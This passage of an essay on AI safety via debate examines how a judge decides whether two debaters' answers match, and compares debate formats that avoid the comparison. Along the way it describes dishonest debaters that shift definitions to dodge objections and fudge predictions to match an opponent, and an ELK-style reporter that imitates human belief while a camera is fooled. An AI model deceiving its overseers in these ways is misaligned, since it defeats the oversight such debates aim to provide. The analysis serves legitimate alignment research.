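| Does the water level change? "No" / "It depends on whether the water is salty" | Neither way | Different, unless the question specifies the water | Same for someone with a glass of tap water |
| Who is coming to dinner? "Paul is" / "Paul and Nina are, and nobody else" | From the longer to the shorter only | Different, since the shorter leaves Nina open | Same for someone who wants to see Paul, different for the cook |
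| How should I travel? "By train, because it's cheaper" / "By train, because it's safer" | Neither way | Same, unless the asker also wants the reason | Same for this trip, perhaps different once fares change |
| What other state ruled Silesia? "Greater Moravia" / "The Holy Roman Empire" | Neither way | No result until someone fixes the reading | Depends on which period the asker has in mind |

The train case shows that a designer has to decide whether reasons are part of the answer. If they aren't, a debater with a false reason counts as giving the same answer as one with a true reason, and no opponent gets to refute the false one. If they are, the reasons have to answer the same "why" question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bas van Fraassen's theory that a why-question consists of a fact, a set of alternatives to it and the kind of reason wanted. "Why take the train?"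 may mean why take the train rather than the plane, or rather than stay at home. "It's cheaper" could be a good answer to the first question but wouldn't answer the second. Two debaters who give different reasons may therefore be answering different questions.

The Silesia example comes from Saparina and Lapata, who define a question as ambiguous if it has several interpretations that lead to different answers. The full conversation first asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia and then which other state did. Greater Moravia ruled it before Bohemia, the early Polish state ruled it after Bohemia, and the Holy Roman Empire ruled it in the 14th century. Saparina and Lapata train a model to state an interpretation with each answer. If debaters did the same, the test could compare only answers based on the same interpretation. Otherwise, the debaters could argue about what the asker meant even though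 both were right about Silesia.

If an answer includes "probably", a designer could ask the debaters for a probability instead. If one then says 70% and the other 75%, somebody has to decide whether the difference is worth debating.

### Why a margin causes trouble

Suppose two numbers count as the same if they differ by no more than 0.5. Then 10.0 matches 10.4, and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 doesn't match 10.8. So sameness within a margin isn't transitive, unlike ordinary equality, where A equals C whenever A equals B and B equals C.

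This is harmless when the test compares only two answers, but importance sampling and the entropy bonus both require the designer to sort many answers into groups. Suppose a network gives 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 equally often, and a program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If 10.4 comes first, all three answers end up in one group, and the importance-sampling weight 1 − P for a debate that starts from 10.0 is zero. If the answers arrive in ascending order, 10.8 starts its own group, and the weight is one third.

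Rounding restores transitivity, because each number has only one rounded value. But it makes the boundaries arbitrary. Rounded to whole numbers, 10.4 and 10.6 are different answers, while 9.6 and 10.4 are the same.

Theories of questions have a similar difficulty. On the partition account, an asker who doesn't care about the difference between possibilities u and w, or between w and v, can't care about the difference between u and v either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason why this should always hold. Jeroen Groenendijk and Salvador Mascarenhas dropped the requirement in 2009, but Ivano Ciardelli and Floris Roelofsen showed that comparing possibilities in pairs still isn't enough for some questions. Suppose exactly two of Ann, Paul and Nina are coming to dinner, and the asker wants the name of one guest. Any two of the three possible pairs of guests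 have a name in common, so the asker doesn't need to distinguish between them. But no name is right in all three cases, and pairwise comparisons can't show that.

### What to settle before comparing

Careful instructions help even human raters. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether one answer could be used in place of the other, and put the exact definition in the general task description, but the raters were often confused about the details. Spelling out the definition in the question itself worked better. The researchers also avoided the word "equivalence" because raters might interpret it in different ways. When a pair of answers had several ratings, two ratings picked at random agreed 92% of the time. These were mostly short answers about a passage the raters could read, so agreement would probably be lower for long answers to questions without a source text.

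Before a person or a model can apply the test in a debate, the designer has to settle:

- which reading of the question the debaters should answer, and what they may assume;
- how specific a complete answer must be;
- which background facts the comparison may take for granted;
- how large a margin to allow, and whether a stated probability is part of the answer;
- whether the reasons are part of the answer;
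- what to do when one answer contains the other, or when both may be right.

Lu and colleagues use formatting rules and also have a language model decide whether answers "represent identical values or meaning". The instruction sets no margin for rounding, so the model has to decide whether 12.34% and 12.35% match.

For the ice cube, a designer could word the question so that it allows only three answers: "A cube of frozen fresh water with a small air pocket floats in fresh water. After it melts, is the level at least 0.1 mm higher, at least 0.1 mm lower, or neither? Choose one and give no reasons." A simple program could then compare the answers.

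Chandak and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark designers keep questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer, and filter out or rewrite the rest. Designers can do this because they already know the answers. A person who asks two debaters what is wrong with an irrigation plan may not know what kinds of answer to expect, and so can't list the options in advance. The debaters may also divide up the possibilities differently, if one answers as an engineer and the other as an economist.

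## Answers that describe the world in different terms

In Demski's irrigation example, the engineer would answer in terms of fluid mechanics, and the economist in terms of incentives and who ought to benefit from a canal the state has paid for. The two answers would share few words, so the judge might not be able to tell whether they agree, conflict or deal with different parts of the problem.

In a hypothetical district, a canal takes in 100 units of water a day in August. Of these, 30 seep into the ground, the farms along the upper canal use 60, and the farms at the far end get the remaining 10, which is less than they need. The district asks two debaters how it could make better use of the water.

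Demski's worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The judge has to know whether the two answers differ, and whether they exclude each other.
2. To find out, the judge has to put both answers into common terms.
3. Common terms may be missing, or several translations may fit equally well and lead to different results.

If all of this is true, there are some pairs of answers that no person or model can classify as the same or different, whichever standard of sameness the designer picks. Demski made the much weaker claim that finding common terms could be difficult.

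### Does the judge have to know?

Shah's rule discards matching answers, so somebody has to decide whether the two answers differ. That decision doesn't have to be certain, because a designer can send every doubtful pair to debate. Occasionally the two debaters will then have given the same answer in different vocabularies. This should be uncommon while both debaters are copies of one network, because copies that tend to give the same answer will probably also word it the same way. An entropy bonus calculated on strings would make it more common.

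Whether the answers exclude each other also matters because, if lining the canal with concrete and charging for water would both work, a zero-sum verdict penalizes one debater for a good answer. Demski suggests just ranking the arguments, and Scott Garrabrant's proposal to have debaters defend unrelated claims takes this idea further. A ranking is enough to pick a winner, but the district also needs to know whether to adopt the winning measure alone or both measures together.

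### Common terms by definition

Two debaters don't need a third, neutral vocabulary if each can define the other's words. Ketland (2020), in *Bases for Structures and Theories I*, explains how this works for "less than" and "at most". Suppose one debater talks about numbers using only "at most" (≤), and the other uses only "less than" (<). Each can define the missing word:

x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y.

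x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y.

Suppose one debater assumes that every number is at most itself, and the other assumes that no number is less than itself. If the first adds a definition of "less than" and the second adds a definition of "at most", their theories become logically equivalent. Logicians call the original theories definitionally equivalent. A judge could then use a fixed rule to translate either debater's answer into the other's vocabulary and compare the two answers.

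The two vocabularies can differ much more than this. Ketland notes that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is definitionally equivalent to a theory of finite sets. Every statement about adding and multiplying therefore has an exact counterpart about sets. So two answers can be the same even if they share no technical terms and seem to be about different things.

Besides a translation in each direction, Ketland requires the two translations to be inverses of each other, meaning that a statement translated into the other vocabulary and back must be equivalent to the original. Answers about irrigation can easily fail this condition. Suppose the engineer says, "Close the upper farms' gates on Mondays," and the economist says, "Give the last farms the sole right to Monday's water." If the last farms use their right, the upper gates stay closed, so the economist's answer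 translates into the engineer's. But the translation leaves out the owner's ability to sell the right. The two answers agree about the first Monday, but if the last farms later sell Monday's water to an orchard upstream, the orchard's gate opens under the economist's plan and stays closed under the engineer's.

Even a perfect formal match doesn't settle what the words refer to. Two basic rules for "less than" are that nothing is less than itself, and that if x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z. Both rules remain true if "greater than" replaces "less than" throughout. The replacement obeys the rules but turns the true statement 3 < 5 into the false statement 3 > 5. (A correct translation also has to switch the numbers, giving 5 > 3.)

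Suppose a debater uses an unfamiliar word, "blip", and the judge knows only that it follows these two rules. "The upper farms' share blips the last farms' share" could mean that the upper farms get less water or more.

Further rules can help show which of the two readings is right. For example, there is a smallest amount of water, which is none, but in principle no largest amount. If the debater's theory also includes that fact, only one reading fits. But a theory may not contain such an asymmetry. The more usual solution is to give an example, such as showing the debater an empty bucket and a full one and asking which amount blips the other.

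### When several translations fit

Quine, an American philosopher, argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that examples don't settle everything either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives a version of his argument in which a translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She has worked out the words for yes and no, so she can test her guess. The speaker says yes when she points to a rabbit of another colour and asks "Gavagai?", and no when she asks about an owl.

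A second translator suspects that these people believe only in particular parts, not whole objects, and writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every yes and no that supports the first translation supports the second equally well. Quine held that there is nothing to meaning beyond what people's observable behaviour reveals, so there is no further fact about which translator is right for more evidence to reveal.

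This example would do no harm in a debate, because "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit-part" are true on exactly the same occasions. A judge who compares whole answers can call them the same without knowing which objects each debater has in mind. Quine's broader claim is more troubling, because it concerns whole sentences. Darmstadter points out in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* that one system of translation may turn a sentence into a truth while another, equally legitimate system turns it into a falsehood. An economist's answer could then agree with the engineer's under one system and contradict it under the other.

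*Word and Object* itself allows that the more directly a sentence is tied to what people can observe, the less its translations can diverge. By that measure, there is little room for divergence over "the meter at the last gate reads 10" but more over "the farms receive a fair share." *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* goes further and argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high. Debaters trained on human writing are also in a much better position than Quine's translator, since they share a language with the judge and can explain their terms.

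Even answers in the same language can use one word in two technical senses. Engineers usually call a canal efficient if most of its water reaches the crops, while economists usually call a distribution efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. One answer can therefore call an irrigation system efficient and another call it inefficient, and both can be true. A judge who compares only the sentences will see a contradiction, but asking what "efficient" means in each answer would remove it.

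Some philosophers doubted that such a request would always work. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in the 1960s that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. He thought the meaning of "mass" had changed between Newton's physics and Einstein's, and that scientists had no neutral language in which to restate both theories and compare them point by point. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes Quine's conclusions as in some ways just as radical.

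Quine's former student Donald Davidson replied in 1974 that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of describing the world makes no sense. He argued that nobody could recognise sounds as a language without translating a good part of it, which requires assuming that the speaker is right about most ordinary things. He also observed that Kuhn himself explained the older theories in modern language.

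Davidson's reply makes it hard to believe that an engineer and an economist could share no terms. They agree about canals, farms, money and the month of August. But the reply doesn't guarantee a single correct translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson accepted that rival interpretations of a speaker will always be possible. He also saw no sharp line between holding a different belief and using a different concept. A same-answer test has to tell these apart whenever two debaters appear to contradict each other, because only a difference in belief is worth debating.

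### Translating between two models of the world

Alignment researchers first encountered this problem with goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a system meant to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The system then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to something that its model of the world may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A person who asks a question in everyday terms and gets an answer that doesn't use them is in a similar position.

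De Blanc's solution is to look for the best pair of maps between the old model and the new one. He considers only models with a finite number of hidden states, and both models must have the same possible actions and the same sensors. Let φ translate states of the new model into states of the old one, and let φ⁻¹ translate back, even if it isn't an exact inverse. For each action x, the maps should satisfy

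φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ,

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ stand for what the old and new models predict the action will do. In other words, translating a state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back should give about the same result as predicting it in the new model directly. De Blanc imposes the same condition in the opposite direction and also requires the translated states to predict the same sensor readings. A program then searches for the maps with the smallest total error.

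He tried this on a corridor that the system first models as having four positions and later as having five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position had no counterpart, and the program divided it almost evenly between the old second position (50.3%) and the old third (49.6%).

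Suppose two debaters had to say where in this corridor a lamp stands. If one says "the third of four positions" and the other "the fourth of five", the map from five to four counts the answers as the same. The map from four to five sends the third of four to the fourth of five with a probability of only 71.5%, and to the middle with a probability of 28.3%. If the second debater had instead said "the middle", the map from five to four would give a probability close to 50% that the answers match. The best available translation may thus give only a probability that two answers are the same, and that probability can depend on which answer the judge translates. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) includes both features in its definition of when two agents have the same concept. A designer who wants a yes or no from such a measure has to choose a cut-off, which raises the same difficulties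 as any other margin.

The corridor also shows how to avoid the confusion between "less than" and "greater than". A mirror-image map would preserve the corridor's shape, but it would predict that a step to the left takes the system to the right. The search penalises that map because both models share the same actions and sensors. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it would require too much computation for large models, and left open what to do if the sensors changed.

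His method also requires somebody to write out both models state by state, which nobody can do for a large neural network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could get such a network to report what it knows. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. But a thief might put a screen in front of the camera. The predicted video would still look good, though the network's internal calculations would have to reflect the screen in some way to predict it. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

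The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers for cases that are simple enough for them to judge. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters could do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator converts the network's own concepts into human ones. If the network records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
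- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and reports that.

They give the same answers until somebody fools the camera. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

An automated same-answer test faces the same ambiguity. A model trained on pairs of answers that people have labelled as the same or different might learn to judge whether two answers are equivalent, or it might learn to predict what a person would say. Both give the same result wherever people compare answers correctly. They can give different results for the engineer and the economist, where the designer most wanted help, because the person labelling the answers may not be able to translate between them.

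Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the direct translator by penalising complexity, since a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the network's concepts get further from human ones, and at some point imitating a person becomes simpler, so the penalty favours the simulator. They also considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many cases, but a bad reporter could learn to give consistent answers.

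A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes the more general objection that two situations can share all the same labelled easy cases but differ in the right answer to a new case. No method can tell them apart from the labels alone, so a safe classifier has to decline to answer. For a same-answer test, this means allowing "can't tell" as a third result and deciding in advance whether such pairs go to debate or to a person.

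Christiano and colleagues concluded that having debaters explain the unfamiliar concepts to the judge wouldn't be enough, even if debate itself worked well. A network may learn something in training with much less computation than it would take to teach it to people. But they were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their conclusion doesn't imply that people will fail to understand an ordinary answer about a canal.

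### Concepts that another agent must also have

A more hopeful result comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which gives conditions that guarantee translation. In the paper's setup, two agents predict the same observations with different models. Each model contains latents, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes.

Suppose the engineer and the economist both predict the readings from two groups of wells at opposite ends of a valley. The engineer explains the readings by the height of the water table, and the economist by something it calls scarcity. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has these conditions:

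- **Agreement on observations.** Both agents divide the observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. Here the parts are the two groups of wells.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. For someone who knows the latent, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** The engineer's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

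Under these conditions, the height of the water table is a function of the economist's scarcity, so anyone who knows the exact scarcity can calculate the height, whatever else the economist's concept includes. This is because the height can be determined from either group of wells, and anything that fully explains the connection between the two groups must contain all the information they share. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called natural. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

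Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on the engineer's latent would give this guarantee. The economist could use the complete list of readings from the first group of wells as its latent. This list explains the connection between the groups, since someone who already has the first group's readings learns nothing more about the second group by being told them again. The engineer's latent is a function of the list only if the first group's readings determine it. The same argument applies to the second group, and the two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

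Real quantities rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The second batch nearly always predicts the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for two equally likely options. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

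Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. Any sizeable piece of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one piece are almost no help in predicting those of another. This at least partly resolves de Blanc's crisis. If the new quantum model makes the same predictions about two pieces of gas and accounts for the connection between them, it determines the temperature, whether or not it includes atoms.

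The guarantee has large gaps as a same-answer test. Natural latents don't always exist, because an exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either part of the observations and that explains everything the parts have in common. The two agents must also make the same predictions about those parts. They can disagree about others, so the debaters could share a concept of the water table but disagree about what a concrete lining would do to it. The theorem also doesn't show which words refer to which latents, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work that out themselves. Finally, it doesn't cover a claim such as "the distribution is fair", which may not be an attempt to explain any observations.

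There is some evidence that concepts tend to overlap. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Researchers have found many human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This counts against the idea that two answers will usually lack shared terms. It is weaker evidence about specialised concepts, which neither babies nor most adults have.

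### Comparing predictions and recommendations

A shared question makes answers easier to compare, as Shah pointed out, partly because it supplies some common terms. If the district asks, "How many units a day will the last farms get next August?", both debaters have to end with a number of units. The judge only needs to translate each answer into the terms of the question, not economics into engineering. A broad question such as "How could we make better use of the water?" supplies far fewer common terms.

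The judge can make up for this by comparing what follows from each answer. Before the debate, the designer lists measurable quantities, such as the flow at the last gate and the level of the water table. Both debaters then state, at the same time, either what they expect each quantity to be if the district adopts a given measure or what the district should do. This method fits Quine's point that translation is most secure for sentences close to observation, and it doesn't require the debaters to share any theoretical concepts.

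But the list has to include the things the asker cares about, and these may be hard to observe. In the vault example, "the diamond is safe" and "there is a screen in front of the camera" can lead to the same predicted video. In the valley, two plans might both keep the fields green in satellite pictures for five years while one drains the groundwater. A judge who compared only the pictures would wrongly count the plans as the same. Adding groundwater to the list solves this case, but only if someone thinks to add it.

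A debater may also state predictions that don't follow from its answer. If it expects to lose, it could predict whatever it thinks its opponent will and hope for a match. The opponent can object that the answer implies something else, but then the two are already debating. Recommendations are harder to fudge, because the district either lines the canal or doesn't. But comparing recommendations misses more disagreements, since two debaters can recommend the same measure for incompatible reasons.

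### Three pairs of answers about the canal

The following invented figures show how the 100 units would be divided under different measures. The assumptions are that a concrete lining halves the seepage and that charging the upper farms reduces their use by 10 units.

| | Seepage | Upper farms | Last farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Lining, if the upper farms take no more than before | 15 | 60 | 25 |
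| Lining, if the upper farms take all the water it saves | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Charging the upper farms | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Lining and charging | 15 | 50 | 35 |

**Compatible answers.** The engineer says, "Line the canal, because too much water seeps away." The economist says, "Charge the upper farms, because they have no reason to save water." The engineer expects the last farms to get 25 units and the economist expects 20, but both can be right because they are predicting the effects of different measures. The recommendations are also compatible, since the district can do both and deliver 35 units. If the district can afford only one and asks which to choose, the recommendations exclude each other, though the predictions still don't. Shah's point about a shared question helps here only if the question includes the budget.

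**Conflicting answers.** The engineer says, "The last farms are short of water because of seepage, and a lining will fix it." The economist says, "The last farms will be short of water for as long as water is free upstream." Because neither answer mentions anything in the other's theory, a hasty judge might think they are about different subjects. The judge can find the conflict by asking both debaters what the meter at the last gate will read if the district lines the canal and charges nothing for water. The engineer says 25, while the economist, who expects the upper farms to take the extra 15 to plant their dry fields, says 10. The two numbers can't both be right, so the debaters can now argue about how much more water the upper farms could use.

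**Answers that only a value judgement can compare.** This time both debaters recommend a lining. The engineer would send the 15 units it saves to the last farms. The economist would sell them to the highest bidder, and both debaters expect orchards on the upper canal to buy them. The debaters agree on every figure. The farms receive 85 units in total under either plan, but the last farms get 25 under the engineer's and 10 under the economist's. Comparing these predictions shows exactly where the plans differ, but not whether the difference matters. The plans are the same answer for a district that cares only about the total, but not for one that wants the last farms to survive. Even if both debaters also agreed that the sale would bring in more money, no measurement could determine how much extra income would justify leaving the last farms short.

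The original argument therefore holds only in part. Definitions and measurable predictions can often provide common terms, and Quine's rival translations are least worrying where the judge can use measurements. The argument still applies in fewer cases, where nobody can work out or observe the answers' consequences, or where the answers differ only in ways that matter to some people but not others.

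### What a person and a model would need to know

To compare the conflicting answers, the judge needs some knowledge of both subjects and of which facts connect them. Free water upstream affects the flow at the last gate only if the upper farms have land to plant and gates wide enough to take more water. A farmer on the district's board may know this about every farm on the canal but not know what an economist means by efficiency. A language model trained on textbooks from both subjects may handle the terms better than the farmer but won't have information about the dry fields unless somebody provides it.

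For the plans that differ only in who gets the water, the judge has to know what the district wants as well as understand the two fields. A board member can say what the district wants with some authority, or ask the rest of the board. A model can only go by what the district has told it or guess from what similar districts have wanted, and if its output is just "same" or "different", nobody will notice that it guessed.

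A designer could have the model translate each answer into the listed quantities and report where they differ, and have a person decide which differences count. The person then wouldn't need to learn fluid mechanics, and the model wouldn't need to guess the district's priorities. The person would still have to trust the translation, though some of it is easy to check, for example by asking the model about past years for which the district has meter readings. Those checks would catch a model that doesn't understand canals, but not one that has learned to give the translation a board member would expect, since for past years the expected translation and the right one are likely to be the same.

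## Debate formats that avoid the comparison or leave it to the debaters

Designers need a same-answer test only when both debaters choose their own answers to the same question. They can avoid the test by assigning the answers in advance, having the debaters defend unrelated claims, letting only one debater answer, or leaving the debaters to work out where they disagree. With these formats, no third party has to compare the answers before the debate, though a comparison still tends to be needed somewhere else.

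### Assigned sides

Kosoy suggested asking only multiple-choice questions and telling each debater which option to defend. For example, one copy of the network might have to argue that the water level rises when the ice cube melts, and another that it stays the same. The debaters then can't pick the same answer, and the judge can't infer anything from who answered first. Demski liked the idea. It is also the usual design in experiments.

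Assigning answers to debaters means that one of them has to defend a wrong answer, which language models can be bad at. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes a project in which people who couldn't program read arguments from language models, then decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project partly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Training might make models better at this, but only by rewarding them for defending falsehoods well. Irving and colleagues had let debaters choose their own answers partly to avoid such rewards.

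Assigning the options also makes the network harder to use after training. In the 2018 game, a user can take the network's answer without holding a debate. A network that has only defended assigned options hasn't learned to choose one, so the user has to supply the options, run a debate and wait for a verdict.

Demski relayed an objection from Misha Yagudin, who thought that questions that look binary rarely are. The right reply is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and such replies can be the most useful because they expose a bad assumption in the question. If the rules don't allow them, the debaters are likely to spend their time arguing about how to interpret the question. Two debaters asked "Are viruses alive?" could agree on every fact about viruses and still have to argue for opposite answers. Adding "it depends" as a third option helps, but two of the three options may then be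 defensible.

OpenAI's researchers wanted physics puzzles with one clearly right answer for the experiments in *Writeup*. While preparing the dishonest side's case, they discovered that several promising questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. When sides are assigned, the comparison is therefore left to whoever writes the question, who has to make sure that the options differ and exclude each other.

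Assigning debaters opposing statements is sometimes not enough to keep them apart. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experimenters wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subtopics and assigned one to each debater. They worried that the debaters, which developers had trained to be truthful, would still converge on one position and word it differently, so they also required each debater to keep to a general stance on the wider topic. In one debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it concentrated on exploratory research. Without the extra rule, the debater defending the false statement could say that the government paid for research while also restricting flights, and the two sides would nearly agree. Under the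 rule, that debater has to argue in line with the view that supersonic aircraft never existed.

The requirement keeps the two sides' positions distinct, but it probably makes the false side easier to refute, because that side has to defend a larger falsehood than the one in its statement. It also works only if the experimenters know the truth about the whole topic in advance, and a designer who wants help with an irrigation plan doesn't know it.

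### Unrelated claims

Garrabrant noticed that a yes-or-no debate can be used to ask an open question. The user can ask whether to eat whatever the debater thinks the user should eat tonight, so the designer doesn't have to list any dishes. But this moves the comparison from the answers to the questions. Under the 2020 rules, a question means whatever the asker would say it means. A reply to Garrabrant's idea pointed out that the asker couldn't say whether the question was equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" without first knowing what the debater recommends.

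His larger proposal drops the shared question altogether. As Demski explained it, the game has four roles:

1. The designer draws two assertions, A and B, which may have nothing to do with each other.
2. One player builds a case for A, and another builds a case for B.
3. A third player criticises the case for A, and a fourth criticises the case for B.
4. A's defender and B's critic form one team, and B's defender and A's critic form the other. The judge decides which team did better.

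For example, A might be that a concrete lining would halve the seepage from the canal, and B that the melting ice cube leaves the water level unchanged. Two assertions drawn this way will hardly ever be the same, so nobody has to check whether they match. They also don't need to exclude each other, because the judge is ranking performances.

The players learn to defend and attack claims, not to answer questions, so a user of the trained system has to phrase a request as a claim, as in the dinner example. A user who wants to build a rocket can ask the system to defend the claim that the user will build it by following the first suggestion in the defence. To defend that claim well, the system has to open with a good suggestion. A user who wants a forecast can ask the system to defend the claim that it will convince the user that the first forecast it mentions is the best one.

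Demski called the need to decide whether two answers differ or exclude each other a "fake difficulty". He thought the usual game had merely hidden how hard it is to rank the arguments. Shah accepted most of this. He thought the case for debate's safety depends on two equally matched players who each gain by finding flaws in the other's arguments, which doesn't require a shared question.

Ranking unlike arguments is still hard, however, and unrelated claims can make the verdict less informative. When two debaters argue for yes and for no on a well-posed question, exactly one of them is right. But if half of all assertions are true and each team defends one drawn independently, both teams are right in a quarter of debates and both are wrong in another quarter. In those debates, the verdict may depend on which claim was easier to defend. Even if both claims are true, a team that has to show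 that 7 is prime will do better than one that has to show how farmers would respond to a water price.

A designer could hold every debate twice, with the teams switching sides the second time, as in duplicate bridge, where different players get the same cards. If the easier claim wins both times, each team has one win and the advantage cancels out. But those debates use twice the resources, and the network learns nothing from them.

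The same-answer test can also come up during the debate. Suppose the system defends "rain" as the best forecast, and its critic says "showers in the afternoon" is better. The judge must then decide whether the critic has offered a different answer or only a more detailed version of the same one. This is better than deciding before the debate, because both players can argue about it. The rocket claim mostly avoids the problem, since the critic only has to show that following the suggestion would be a mistake.

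### One answer and a critic

A less drastic change is to have only one debater answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) do this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using a format they call proposer-critic debate and credit to an earlier post by Elasky and Nakasako. The proposer writes a solution. The critic reads it and declares whether it agrees before either debater makes a speech. They then write two rounds of speeches, simultaneously within each round and without changing sides, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

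The format isn't zero-sum. If the judge decides correctly, the outcomes are:

| | Critic agrees | Critic disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | Both win | Proposer wins |
| Solution is wrong | Both lose | Critic wins |

There is no second answer to compare with the first, so the designer has no matches to discard. The judge still gives a verdict on a solution the critic agrees with, and can reward or punish the proposer for it. The critic also doesn't have to attack a solution it believes is right. Elasky and colleagues contrast this with open debate, an earlier format in which one debater chose its position and the other had to oppose it. Because the proposer gives its own answers, a designer who trained one this way could use it without holding debates. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models, though, and tested only how well judges labelled the solutions. Debate improved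 on consultancy in three of their five pairings of debater and judge.

Their two sets of tasks show when a critic has to judge whether an answer is acceptable rather than whether it matches the critic's own. The first set consists of 976 programming problems, and test cases decide whether a program is correct. Two very different programs can pass all the tests, so a critic that disagreed whenever the proposer's program differed from its own would often be wrong. It has to examine the proposer's program instead. The second set consists of 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Only one grid counts as correct, so a critic that has solved the puzzle can do the same-answer test itself by checking whether the two grids are identical.

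For answers in prose, the choice between "agree" and "disagree" is often too coarse. Suppose the proposer says that the water level stays the same when floating ice melts because ice is as dense as water. The level does stay the same, but ice is less dense. A critic who agrees leaves the false reason unchallenged, and one who disagrees may lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

Dropping the second answer also loses information. If the proposer gives a mediocre answer that contains no error, a critic can truthfully agree with it, and the judge never hears of a better one. In the original game, a rival would have had a reason to offer it. This loss could matter a lot for a question like "How could we make better use of the water?", though not for a grid puzzle with one solution.

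### Questions to an earlier copy

Another approach lets both debaters speak and has them find the exact point on which they disagree. *Writeup* does this in rounds. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then raises objections to the other's argument. The debater who receives an objection may challenge it or concede it, and a conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. This question makes sense even when the claim and the objection are compatible.

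In one example, a dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and an honest debater says there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where they claim five and four, and then to the primes "between 5 and 10", where they claim two and one. The dishonest total depends on counting 5 twice, once in the lower range and once in the upper. The dishonest debater can defend its count for the upper range by saying that "between" includes 5, or defend its sum by saying that "between" excludes 5, depending on which one the honest debater attacks.

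Longer arguments gave OpenAI's debaters more room for this. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, it sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. On one reading the displacement increases but the tub needn't overflow, and on the other the displacement doesn't increase. The debater defended whichever reading suited the objection. It was hard to point out this switch in 250 characters, and judges didn't reliably follow the explanation.

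The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent about something the opponent wrote. The copy is restored to the moment just after the opponent wrote it, so it hasn't seen later objections and can't fit its definition to them. In the primes example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two is false. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and quote the most useful exchange to the judge, who doesn't have to read the others.

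If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack. If it doesn't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In the idealised mathematical version, this extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. But a dishonest debater gains by coordinating with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to another. The researchers thought the resulting game might have no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

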